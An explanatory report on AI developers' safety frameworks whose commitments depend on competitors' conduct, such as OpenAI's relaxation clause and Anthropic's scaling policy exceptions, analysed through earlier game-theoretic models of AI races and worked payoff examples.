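# Safety commitments that depend on competitors: from early analyses of AI races to the frameworks of frontier developers

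## What does it mean for a safety commitment to depend on competitors?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety commitments that depend partly on what their competitors do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and the protections it requires when a model has them. OpenAI wrote in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

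OpenAI attached conditions, among them that it would publicly acknowledge any such change and would still protect its models better than the rival did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) justifies the clause on the grounds that a rival's poorly protected system could raise the level of risk in the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. To work out what OpenAI has promised, a reader therefore has to know what other developers have released and how well they protect it, as well as looking at OpenAI's own models. The wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

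### Frontier safety frameworks

OpenAI's document is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.) METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, piloted the first one that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with such frameworks.

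At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, those developers had promised to publish frameworks. An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces part of the undertaking, including a promise not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep its risks below the company's thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and noted that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published one. So some of the rivals that a clause like OpenAI's might concern have made no public promises that can be compared with OpenAI's.

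Frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or loss of control of a model, such as security, access limits and monitoring. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens.

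In practice the process runs roughly like this:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own safety leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or whether it needs deeper testing, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts.
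3. If the model has crossed it, a second report describes the planned safeguards and how well they work. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or ask for stronger protection.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

For models at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before outside release, and for models at the Critical level, it must have them in place during development. The company had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level, so the 2025 text required it to halt further development until it had.

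That last instruction is a pause commitment, a promise to stop or delay training or release until safeguards are adequate. Such a commitment came close to being tested in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. The company paused the Astra work that did not meet its tightened security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Work that met them could continue, so this was much less than a halt to development, though OpenAI's finding was still preliminary. OpenAI has also held back a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra and now requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

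The simplest pause commitments mention only the developer making them. The central promise of Anthropic's early *Responsible Scaling Policy* took this form. The May 2025 version still opened by recalling a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI), this meant in practice that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Even this promise had an exception that depended on competitors. In a footnote added in October 2024, Anthropic said that it might lower the safeguards it required if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

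### Who writes the frameworks and who enforces them

The developers write, interpret and revise these documents. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether the outcomes were safe.

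The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management by AI developers as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some practices legal requirements. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is not yet clear exactly what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that requires a framework. OpenAI now covers these duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with internal practices that go beyond the law.

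A competitor-dependent clause makes a developer's safeguards, thresholds or pauses depend on what other developers do. If a regulator can only hold a company to the text of its own framework, such a clause matters more than its length suggests, because a developer that lowered its safeguards under it would presumably reply that it had followed the framework exactly.

The rest of the text is often vague anyway. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for Anthropic's policy of May 2025. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Still, the researchers found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as a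 pause, and it is hard to tell when a company has broken such a promise.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Much of the case for considering competitors depends on whether a developer counts absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk a developer's models pose, regardless of other developers. Marginal risk is the risk those models add to what other available models already pose.

In an example with invented numbers, developer A has the only model of its kind. The chance of a catastrophic attack each year is 1% if A's safeguards are weak and 0.1% if they are strong. Developer B then releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Attackers can use either model, so if A's safeguards are also weak, the chance is slightly higher, at 1.1%. A's absolute risk is still 1%, but its marginal risk is only 0.1 percentage points, because B's model alone would create a 1% chance.

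| A's safeguards | B's safeguards | Yearly chance of a catastrophic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 1.1% |
| Strong | Weak | 1.01% |
| Strong | Strong | 0.11% |

If A tightens its safeguards alone, it bears the whole burden and removes less than a tenth of the danger, whereas the two together would remove nine tenths. Google DeepMind (2025) made a similar point about protecting models from theft. It called this a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all of them end up with a result they like less than what they would get by cooperating. It warned that one developer's security measures lose much of their social value if the rest of the field does not apply them.

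But B can make the same calculation. B's marginal risk is also 0.1 points, so the two marginal risks add up to 0.2 points when the actual chance of an attack is 1.1%, which leaves most of the risk out of both companies' figures.

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". B's weak safeguards are unavoidable for A only if nothing A does would change them. If B's safeguards are weak because B expects A's to be weak, A's own policy is part of the cause. However, Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even where it thinks its marginal contribution is small.

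Marginal reasoning also plays a part in decisions where no company has invoked a special clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how well their developers protect them.

### Five kinds of clause

Developers can write their competitors into a framework in at least five ways.

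- A relaxation clause lets a developer lower its safeguards when a rival acts without comparable ones. OpenAI's sentence of April 2025 is the standard example.
- A reciprocal commitment obliges a developer to be as careful as its rivals when they are careful. Anthropic aims to stay in line with its safety recommendations for the whole industry in cases where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.
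- A lead condition is a promise to delay only while the developer is clearly ahead. Anthropic will delay, if necessary, when it has a model that could take over or dramatically speed up its own AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it will stop delaying once it no longer believes its lead is significant.
- A developer can state that its adoption of the whole framework depends on the rest of the field. Google DeepMind once wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.
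- A developer can set a threshold that counts a model as dangerous only if it enables something no other model does. Under a rule of this kind, a model that helps people break into well-defended networks would not reach the threshold if a rival's model already gave the same help.

Broadly, a relaxation clause releases a developer from a duty, and a reciprocal commitment creates one, but the two can lead to the same conduct. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards if its rivals are careful and may lower them if a rival is not. A developer under a reciprocal commitment has to be careful if its rivals are, and has no such duty otherwise. The two differ when nobody can tell what the rivals are doing, which may be most of the time. OpenAI has to keep its full safeguards until it has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection, whereas Anthropic's reciprocal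 commitment does not bind it until it is confident that the others are careful. Anthropic also has plans that it expects to carry out whatever anyone else does.

A lead condition creates a real and possibly burdensome duty to wait, but the duty falls on at most one developer at a time. In a close race between two companies, neither has a clear lead, so neither would have to wait. That is probably also the situation in which it would be hardest to get them to wait by other means.

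The old sentence in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* did not specify what would trigger it or what would follow, so a reader could not tell which of the company's promises it qualified. The September 2025 version no longer contained that sentence. In it, the company wrote only that its mitigations would protect society effectively if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This is a claim about how well the measures work, and it does not by itself excuse the company from carrying them out.

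The threshold that looks for a unique danger is the least visible of the five. A developer that uses a relaxation clause has to admit that its model is dangerous and explain why it is protecting it less. Under a uniqueness threshold, the duty never arises if other models pose the same danger, so the developer has nothing to announce. The effect depends on the baseline. OpenAI also asks whether a capability is "net new", but it compares against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as the comparison for one of its thresholds on biological and chemical weapons. Those baselines are fixed, whereas a baseline of whatever else is on the market rises as more capable models are released, so a model that would have crossed the threshold one year might not the next, although it is just as dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative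 to competitors and warned that this could let standards weaken across the field.

Each of these clauses may give rivals assurance, meaning well-founded confidence that others will hold back if they do, or may only permit a developer to match its least careful rival. Which it does depends on whether it binds the developer when rivals are careful, whether outsiders can check what triggers it, whether it limits any relaxation and provides for reversing it, and whether rivals know about it in advance.

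## What did analyses of AI races before 2023 say would make restraint hold?

Researchers were writing about races between AI developers ten years before Anthropic piloted the first framework. Their work helps show what a competitor-dependent clause would have to do, whether or not the people who drafted the frameworks drew on it. They generally concluded that a developer will hold back if it has good reason to expect its rivals to do the same, would not lose too much by being wrong about them, and would gain little by cheating. They disagreed about how much developers should know about one another.

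### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
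- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad for them as a disaster.

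In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, it now runs a greater risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the two effects balance, at *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*). If that number is above 1, they take full precautions.

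With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both chose total safety, each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. But a team that was certain its rival would choose total safety would still do best to cut its own safety to about 0.82, because that would improve its odds of winning. So in this model, trusting a rival to be safe is not enough to make a team choose total safety.

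When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. If the leader has safety *s* and lead Δ, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will therefore leave the leader alone only if *s* is no higher than Δ / *e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain at most 30% of full safety without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. This is roughly the reasoning behind a lead condition, except that in the model the leader's safety rises gradually with its lead, whereas a lead condition has a cut-off.

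The table below gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At that value, teams can differ in capability by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
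| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having more teams and more enmity between them makes disaster more likely. They were surprised to find that disaster also becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know its position has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

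But extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

The remedies follow from the formulas. Teams can lower *e* by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and they can lower *n* by merging. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested that friendlier teams could agree to take more care than they otherwise would in the race. They thought keeping capabilities secret might sometimes help, but noted that secrecy could make such agreements harder to reach.

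The model is very simple, as the paper notes, and the exact percentages mean little. It has one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Today several companies sell comparable AI models, and each careless release can add to the danger. In the model, teams also choose their level of safety only once, so none can promise to be careful for as long as the others are.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

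In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race with too little time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

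In terms of the 2013 model, OpenAI was offering to reduce the number of teams by one when the race would be most dangerous. The Charter's promise also gives a leader a reason to be careful, because OpenAI would help a careful leader but compete with a careless one. The relaxation clause that OpenAI wrote in 2025 is nearly the reverse, since it describes what OpenAI might do if a rival was not careful.

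Still, it would be hard for a rival to rely on the promise:

- OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned and safety-conscious. If two developers each made this promise and each thought the other reckless, both would go on racing.
- The trigger is a forecast, and people who work on AI disagree widely about such forecasts.
- The promise applies if the other project comes close "before we do". If both are close, which is when a race would be fiercest, it is not clear that OpenAI would have to do anything.
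- OpenAI made no promise about a leader that is careless.

It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. In a later essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI described it as a clause about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them" and listed it, along with a cap on its shareholders' earnings, among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

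In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He did not mention the Charter or its promise to assist a rival. He did write that he expected OpenAI would at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

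That may go slightly too far. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Altman did not withdraw it. But he promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, and he did not explain why he left this one out. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A company that believes this seems unlikely to stand aside for a single project, and a rival would probably be unwise to plan on it.

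### Why companies that want to be careful might race anyway

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers at OpenAI, took up the problem in 2019, the year after the Charter. Their paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, starts from the reasons any company has to make its products safe. Customers pay more for safe products, courts can make the company pay for accidents, and regulators can punish it.

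They argued that each of these works less well for AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and developers may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, and companies could move to another country to avoid regulation.

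Competition weakens these incentives further. Testing takes time and money, and the time may matter more if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage. When one company cuts its testing to move faster, the others have a reason to follow. Askell and colleagues thought this could continue until winning was barely worth it. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not all do the same. The most plausible explanation they found was that regulation and liability set a minimum level of safety in older industries.

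They acknowledged weak points in this argument. Late entrants to a market often do better than early ones, and if that is true of AI, companies have less reason to rush. They presented the paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction.

A race of this kind is a collective action problem. In Askell and colleagues' definition, each party thinks it will do better by not cooperating, "given what we expect others will do". Under a stricter definition, which they took from the philosopher Jon Elster, each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do. The difference matters for competitor-dependent clauses. Under the stricter definition, telling a developer that its rivals are careful gives it no reason to be careful. Under the weaker one, the developer may be racing only because it expects the others to race, and good evidence that they will not could be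 enough to stop it.

To find out when a company would cooperate, Askell and colleagues compared what it can expect from cooperating with what it can expect from "defecting", given the chance that its rival cooperates. They found five things that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: the company thinks its rival will probably cooperate.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if both cooperate.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it cooperates and the rival does not.
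- Low advantage: it gains little by defecting against a rival that cooperates.
- Shared downside: it loses a lot if neither cooperates.

Trust is the closest of these to assurance, but assurance also has to be well founded and to depend on what the developer itself does. Askell and colleagues made a similar adjustment for races that unfold over time, where the relevant factors are how likely a rival is to cooperate if the developer does, and how likely it is to stop cooperating if the developer stops. A rival that would be careful in any case gives a developer no extra reason to be careful itself.

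Both trust and distrust can also reinforce themselves. If one company shows that it trusts another less, the other has reason to trust it less in return, and a single misunderstanding can start this process. Askell and colleagues therefore saw some value in forgiveness, meaning that a company should not give up on cooperation after every apparent breach. They also warned that their model simplifies the real world, where companies can be more or less careful and can fall short without meaning to. If an agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it.

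"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) proposed four strategies. People who write and speak about AI should correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do, and help companies see that their rivals share their worries about safety. Companies could work together on research they all need, including safety research. They could also open more of their work to outside scrutiny, preferably in stages, so that no company discloses much more than its rivals. Governments, customers and the companies themselves could reward high standards and punish low ones.

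Askell and colleagues wanted companies to agree on a level of safety and go on competing over everything else. They also cited industries that had tried to regulate themselves. The American nuclear power industry's programme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose serious penalties. If so, promises between competitors may hold best when a third party can enforce them.

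Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed the wider literature on collective action and AI and came to a similar set of options. De Neufville's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists three main kinds of solution: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation within the AI community. A safety framework with a clause about competitors is mainly a form of self-organisation, unless a law requires it.

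### Why rivals need evidence

A trustworthy company can still fail to reassure its rivals if they have no way of knowing that it is trustworthy. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), a large group from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, took up this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The paper listed questions that different people should be able to answer about AI systems, including whether a developer can verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage".

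They thought developers could not answer it at the time. Many companies had published ethical principles, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following them. Brundage and colleagues called for verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and for which people can weigh evidence. "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" is too vague to check. A promise to follow a particular set of rules on data use is easier to check, if someone can inspect the records.

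Brundage and colleagues gave competition as one reason to make developers' claims verifiable. If developers can't verify each other's claims, those who guess that others are cutting corners may do the same. This argument does not really contradict the finding that knowledge made the 2013 race more dangerous, because Armstrong and colleagues modelled what teams know about each other's capabilities, while Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to know about each other's conduct. A developer may reassure rivals by telling them how well it protects its model, but alarm them by telling them how close it is to a breakthrough. In practice, the two kinds of information may be hard to separate, because a developer that announces new safeguards for a dangerous capability also reveals that it has the capability.

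The report covers many ways of producing evidence. Outside auditors could look at confidential material and report whether a company's claims were true, without publishing the material. Companies could record how much computing power they use, which is easier to verify than most things because inspectors can count physical chips. Some measures would change incentives directly. If a company promised to give away much of any extremely large profits, its rivals would have less to fear from its success, which would lower *e* in the 2013 model.

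Brundage and colleagues also compared AI with arms control, where no higher authority can enforce agreements. States mostly rely on reciprocity, since a state that breaks an agreement can expect others to build the same weapon. This makes agreements fragile, because a state that cannot see what others are doing may assume they are cheating and start to cheat itself. In the early twentieth century, countries wanted to restrain submarine warfare, aerial bombing and poison gas, but the restraint did not last in wartime. Some restraint has held without any formal agreement, though, as with neutron bombs.

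The report gives four conditions under which arms control is more likely to work:

1. There is a clear line between what is allowed and what is not.
2. People see the weapon as more horrible than it is useful.
3. States can make sure that others are complying.
4. The agreement needs only a few states to work.

The second condition seems the hardest for AI companies to meet, because a model that customers want to buy might also be able to help with cyberattacks or weapons. The fourth condition depends on how many developers can build dangerous models, and that number may grow.

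Antitrust law is also an obstacle to developers simply agreeing to hold back. American courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for agreements that restrict competition. In a case about professional engineers, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition was itself dangerous. Brundage and colleagues thought rivals could still cooperate on safety in many ways if they took care over the law. But the obstacle might give a developer some reason to publish its own clause on what it will do if others are careful, instead of signing an agreement with them.

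### An example with numbers

The following example is invented for this report, using Askell and colleagues' method. Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same ones.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Both developers like mutual restraint best. The worst result for either is to hold back alone, because that developer loses the market and the world gets a careless model anyway. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice if 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be more than 2/3. A developer that thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will hold back should therefore race, even though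 it would much prefer that neither did.

Now suppose a clause lets the developer stop holding back if the rival races. The developer still loses some time before it notices, so it ends up with 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would have had from racing at the start but far more than 0. The expected payoff of holding back is now 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), and holding back is the better choice if *p* is more than 1/3. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the clause has lowered the developer's exposure. The strongest argument for a relaxation clause is that it makes holding back worthwhile for a developer with only modest confidence in its rivals.

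But the developer may use the exit by mistake, for example because it believes a false rumour, misjudges a rival's safeguards or persuades itself of something convenient. Let *q* be the chance that it does this when the rival is being careful, and suppose both then race and get 2 each. The condition becomes *p* > 0.5 / (1.5 − 2*q*). If *q* is 1/4, *p* has to be more than 1/2. If *q* is 1/2, *p* would have to be more than 1, so no amount of confidence in the rival is enough.

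Restraint holds more easily if the developers can repair a mistake. Suppose they notice it and resume holding back soon enough to end up with 3 each instead of 2. The condition is then *p* > 0.5 / (1.5 − *q*), and even a developer that is wrong half the time should hold back if *p* is more than 1/2.

| Arrangement | Holding back pays if *p* is more than |
|---|---|
| No exit | 2/3 |
| Exit, never used by mistake | 1/3 |
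| Exit, used by mistake a quarter of the time | 1/2 |
| Exit, used by mistake half the time | No value of *p* is enough |
| Exit, used by mistake half the time but soon reversed | 1/2 |

These results hold only if the 3 in the first table is lower than the 4. If the payoff from racing against a careful rival were 5, a developer would race however sure it was of the rival, and an exit would not change that. The two-team race in the 2013 model has this structure. In such a race, confidence in rivals would help only if something else made cheating less attractive, such as a fine or the prospect that the rival would soon find out and respond. A main question in the debate about these clauses is therefore how much a developer gains by being the only one to cut corners. Askell and colleagues thought repeated dealings could turn the harder kind of problem into the easier kind, because a company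 that cheats today can expect others to cheat it tomorrow.

### Four tests for a clause

The texts and the example give a reason for each of the four tests of a competitor-dependent clause.

1. Does it bind the developer when its rivals are careful? A rival's decision depends on the chance that the developer will hold back if the rival does. A clause raises that chance only if it commits the developer to something, or sits alongside a promise that does. If a developer merely says that it may relax its safeguards when others are careless, and has made no firm promise about what it will do otherwise, its rivals have learned nothing that should make them more careful. The Charter does fairly well on this test, since OpenAI said "we commit" and described what it would do for a careful rival.

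2. Can outsiders check the trigger? In the example, everything depends on how often the developer uses the exit by mistake, and a developer that judges its rivals in private, with a commercial interest in the answer, is likely to be wrong more often. The mistake also hurts the careful rival, which ends up with 2 instead of 4 through no fault of its own. This is where Brundage and colleagues' demand for verifiable claims applies most directly, and where the Charter does badly, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell when a project counts as value-aligned or has a better-than-even chance of success.

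3. Does it limit any relaxation and provide for reversing it? The teams in the 2013 model reach a dangerous level of safety by a series of small cuts, each a response to someone else's. A limit stops this at some point, for example by requiring the developer to stay more careful than the rival it is responding to. A way back is the practical form of the forgiveness that Askell and colleagues recommended. It could be a date on which the relaxation ends unless the developer can show that the reason for it still holds. The Charter has nothing to limit, since it does not allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards.

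4. Do rivals know about it in advance? A clause that rivals have never heard of protects the developer but cannot influence them. If they do know about it, it may also deter them, because they can expect a response if they race. Suppose that both developers in the example have the exit, that neither uses it by mistake, and that racing against a careful rival therefore pays only 2.5. Holding back then pays if *p* is more than 1/4, compared with 1/3 before. For this to work, rivals have to know about the current version of the clause and believe that the developer still means it, and OpenAI has left both in doubt for the Charter.

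## How did competitors enter the first safety frameworks of 2023 and 2024?

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, published the general proposal that Anthropic had drawn on. Both organizations had to decide what a careful developer should do if its competitors were careless. METR advised developers to include an exception to their commitments for that situation. Anthropic's first policy allowed almost no exception, but the company added a much broader one in October 2024.

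### METR's proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the basic parts of a framework: thresholds, safeguards, tests, a commitment to pause, and ways for outsiders to tell whether a developer was keeping its commitments. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. METR hoped such a framework would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found something dangerous.

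METR saw that such policies could backfire. If careful developers slowed down and careless ones went as fast as they could, the policies might fail to reduce risk or even increase it. It suggested that developers write some flexibility into their policies, roughly as follows:

- The developer must believe that the risks from other developers' scaling are unacceptably high, and it must have exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation.
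- In some scenarios it may then go on scaling, while it works with governments on immediate limits that would apply to every developer, including itself.
- It must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe. It must be clear that AI systems, including its own, pose an immediate risk of catastrophe.

The developer would still have to test its models rigorously.

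This is a relaxation clause, but using it would be uncomfortable. A company that invoked it could not argue that its models were acceptable because they added little to the danger. It would have to admit to its own staff that it was doing something unsafe, which is probably the strongest protection against casual use. However, METR did not require the company to tell the public or rival developers, so a rival might not learn that the company had stopped holding back.

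METR looked to governments to deal with developers that never adopted a policy. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and hoped that companies' experience with them would help regulators write better rules. International enforcement might include treaties and conditional sanctions. In October 2023 METR edited the page because readers worried that people would see these policies as a good substitute for regulation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom METR credited with much of the proposal's content, took the same view in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought Anthropic's policy already reduced risk because it made protective measures more urgent and made Anthropic more likely to pause if it could not put those measures in place quickly enough.

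So METR meant its clause as a stopgap that a developer could use until governments regulated the companies that refused to slow down.

### Pausing together

Alaga and Schuett took a different approach in *Coordinated Pausing*, also from 2023. They proposed that developers should pause because of each other's test results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a paper on antitrust law, describes a version in which each developer makes an agreement with the same outside auditor:

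1. The auditor tests all the frontier models that these developers build for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, the auditor tells its developer, which pauses certain research and development.
3. The auditor also notifies the other developers, and they pause certain research and development too.

In another version, governments would require the pauses by law.

A rival's dangerous model can release a developer from its duty to pause under METR's clause, but creates a duty to pause under Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Their scheme removes much of the competitive disadvantage of honest testing, because a developer that finds its own model dangerous does not fall behind the others. In the earlier payoff example, the worst result for a developer was to hold back alone, which cannot happen among developers that keep their agreements with a shared auditor. The auditor also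 deals with much of the problem of checking, because it sees everyone's results.

But the auditor can only stop the developers that have signed. If a capable company stays out, it catches up while the others pause, which is the problem METR's clause was supposed to handle. A careful developer may also be unwilling to sign if it expects to stop work repeatedly because of other companies' models.

Antitrust law is another difficulty. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that these cross-commitments may work like a coordinated restraint on output, because one company's failed test would reduce what another company produces. Pauses required by law would not violate antitrust law. The paper adds that OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a rival could also raise antitrust issues, depending on the facts. A developer that publishes its own clause to avoid these problems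 gives up the mutual promise and the shared auditor.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could replicate itself without human help. Each higher level required stricter security and release conditions.

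The pause commitment applied "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The procedure was:

1. Test for the next level each time a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and every three months in any case.
2. Set the tests to give a warning early, with a sixfold margin before the level of real concern.
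3. If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level were not ready, stop training and investigate.
4. Resume only after finding that the test had been too cautious and replacing it, or after defining the next level and putting its security measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the level, lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

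Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This matters for assuring rivals, who have little reason to believe a company will pause if pausing would bankrupt it.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned rivals in a footnote about how to measure danger. Anthropic would measure a model's risk against a baseline that left out other advanced AI systems. It might later move a model down a level if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but it would not count information that people could get from other companies' language models. Anthropic said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom", and added that a catastrophic risk from other models would not make it acceptable for its own to pose one. In this report's terms, Anthropic did not let marginal risk decide which safeguards a model needed.

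The exception, later in the document, was for an extreme emergency, in which Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely to be imminent unless someone stopped it, where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governmental authorities and would present its case publicly as far as possible. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust presumably also had a say, since the exception was listed under the procedure for policy changes.

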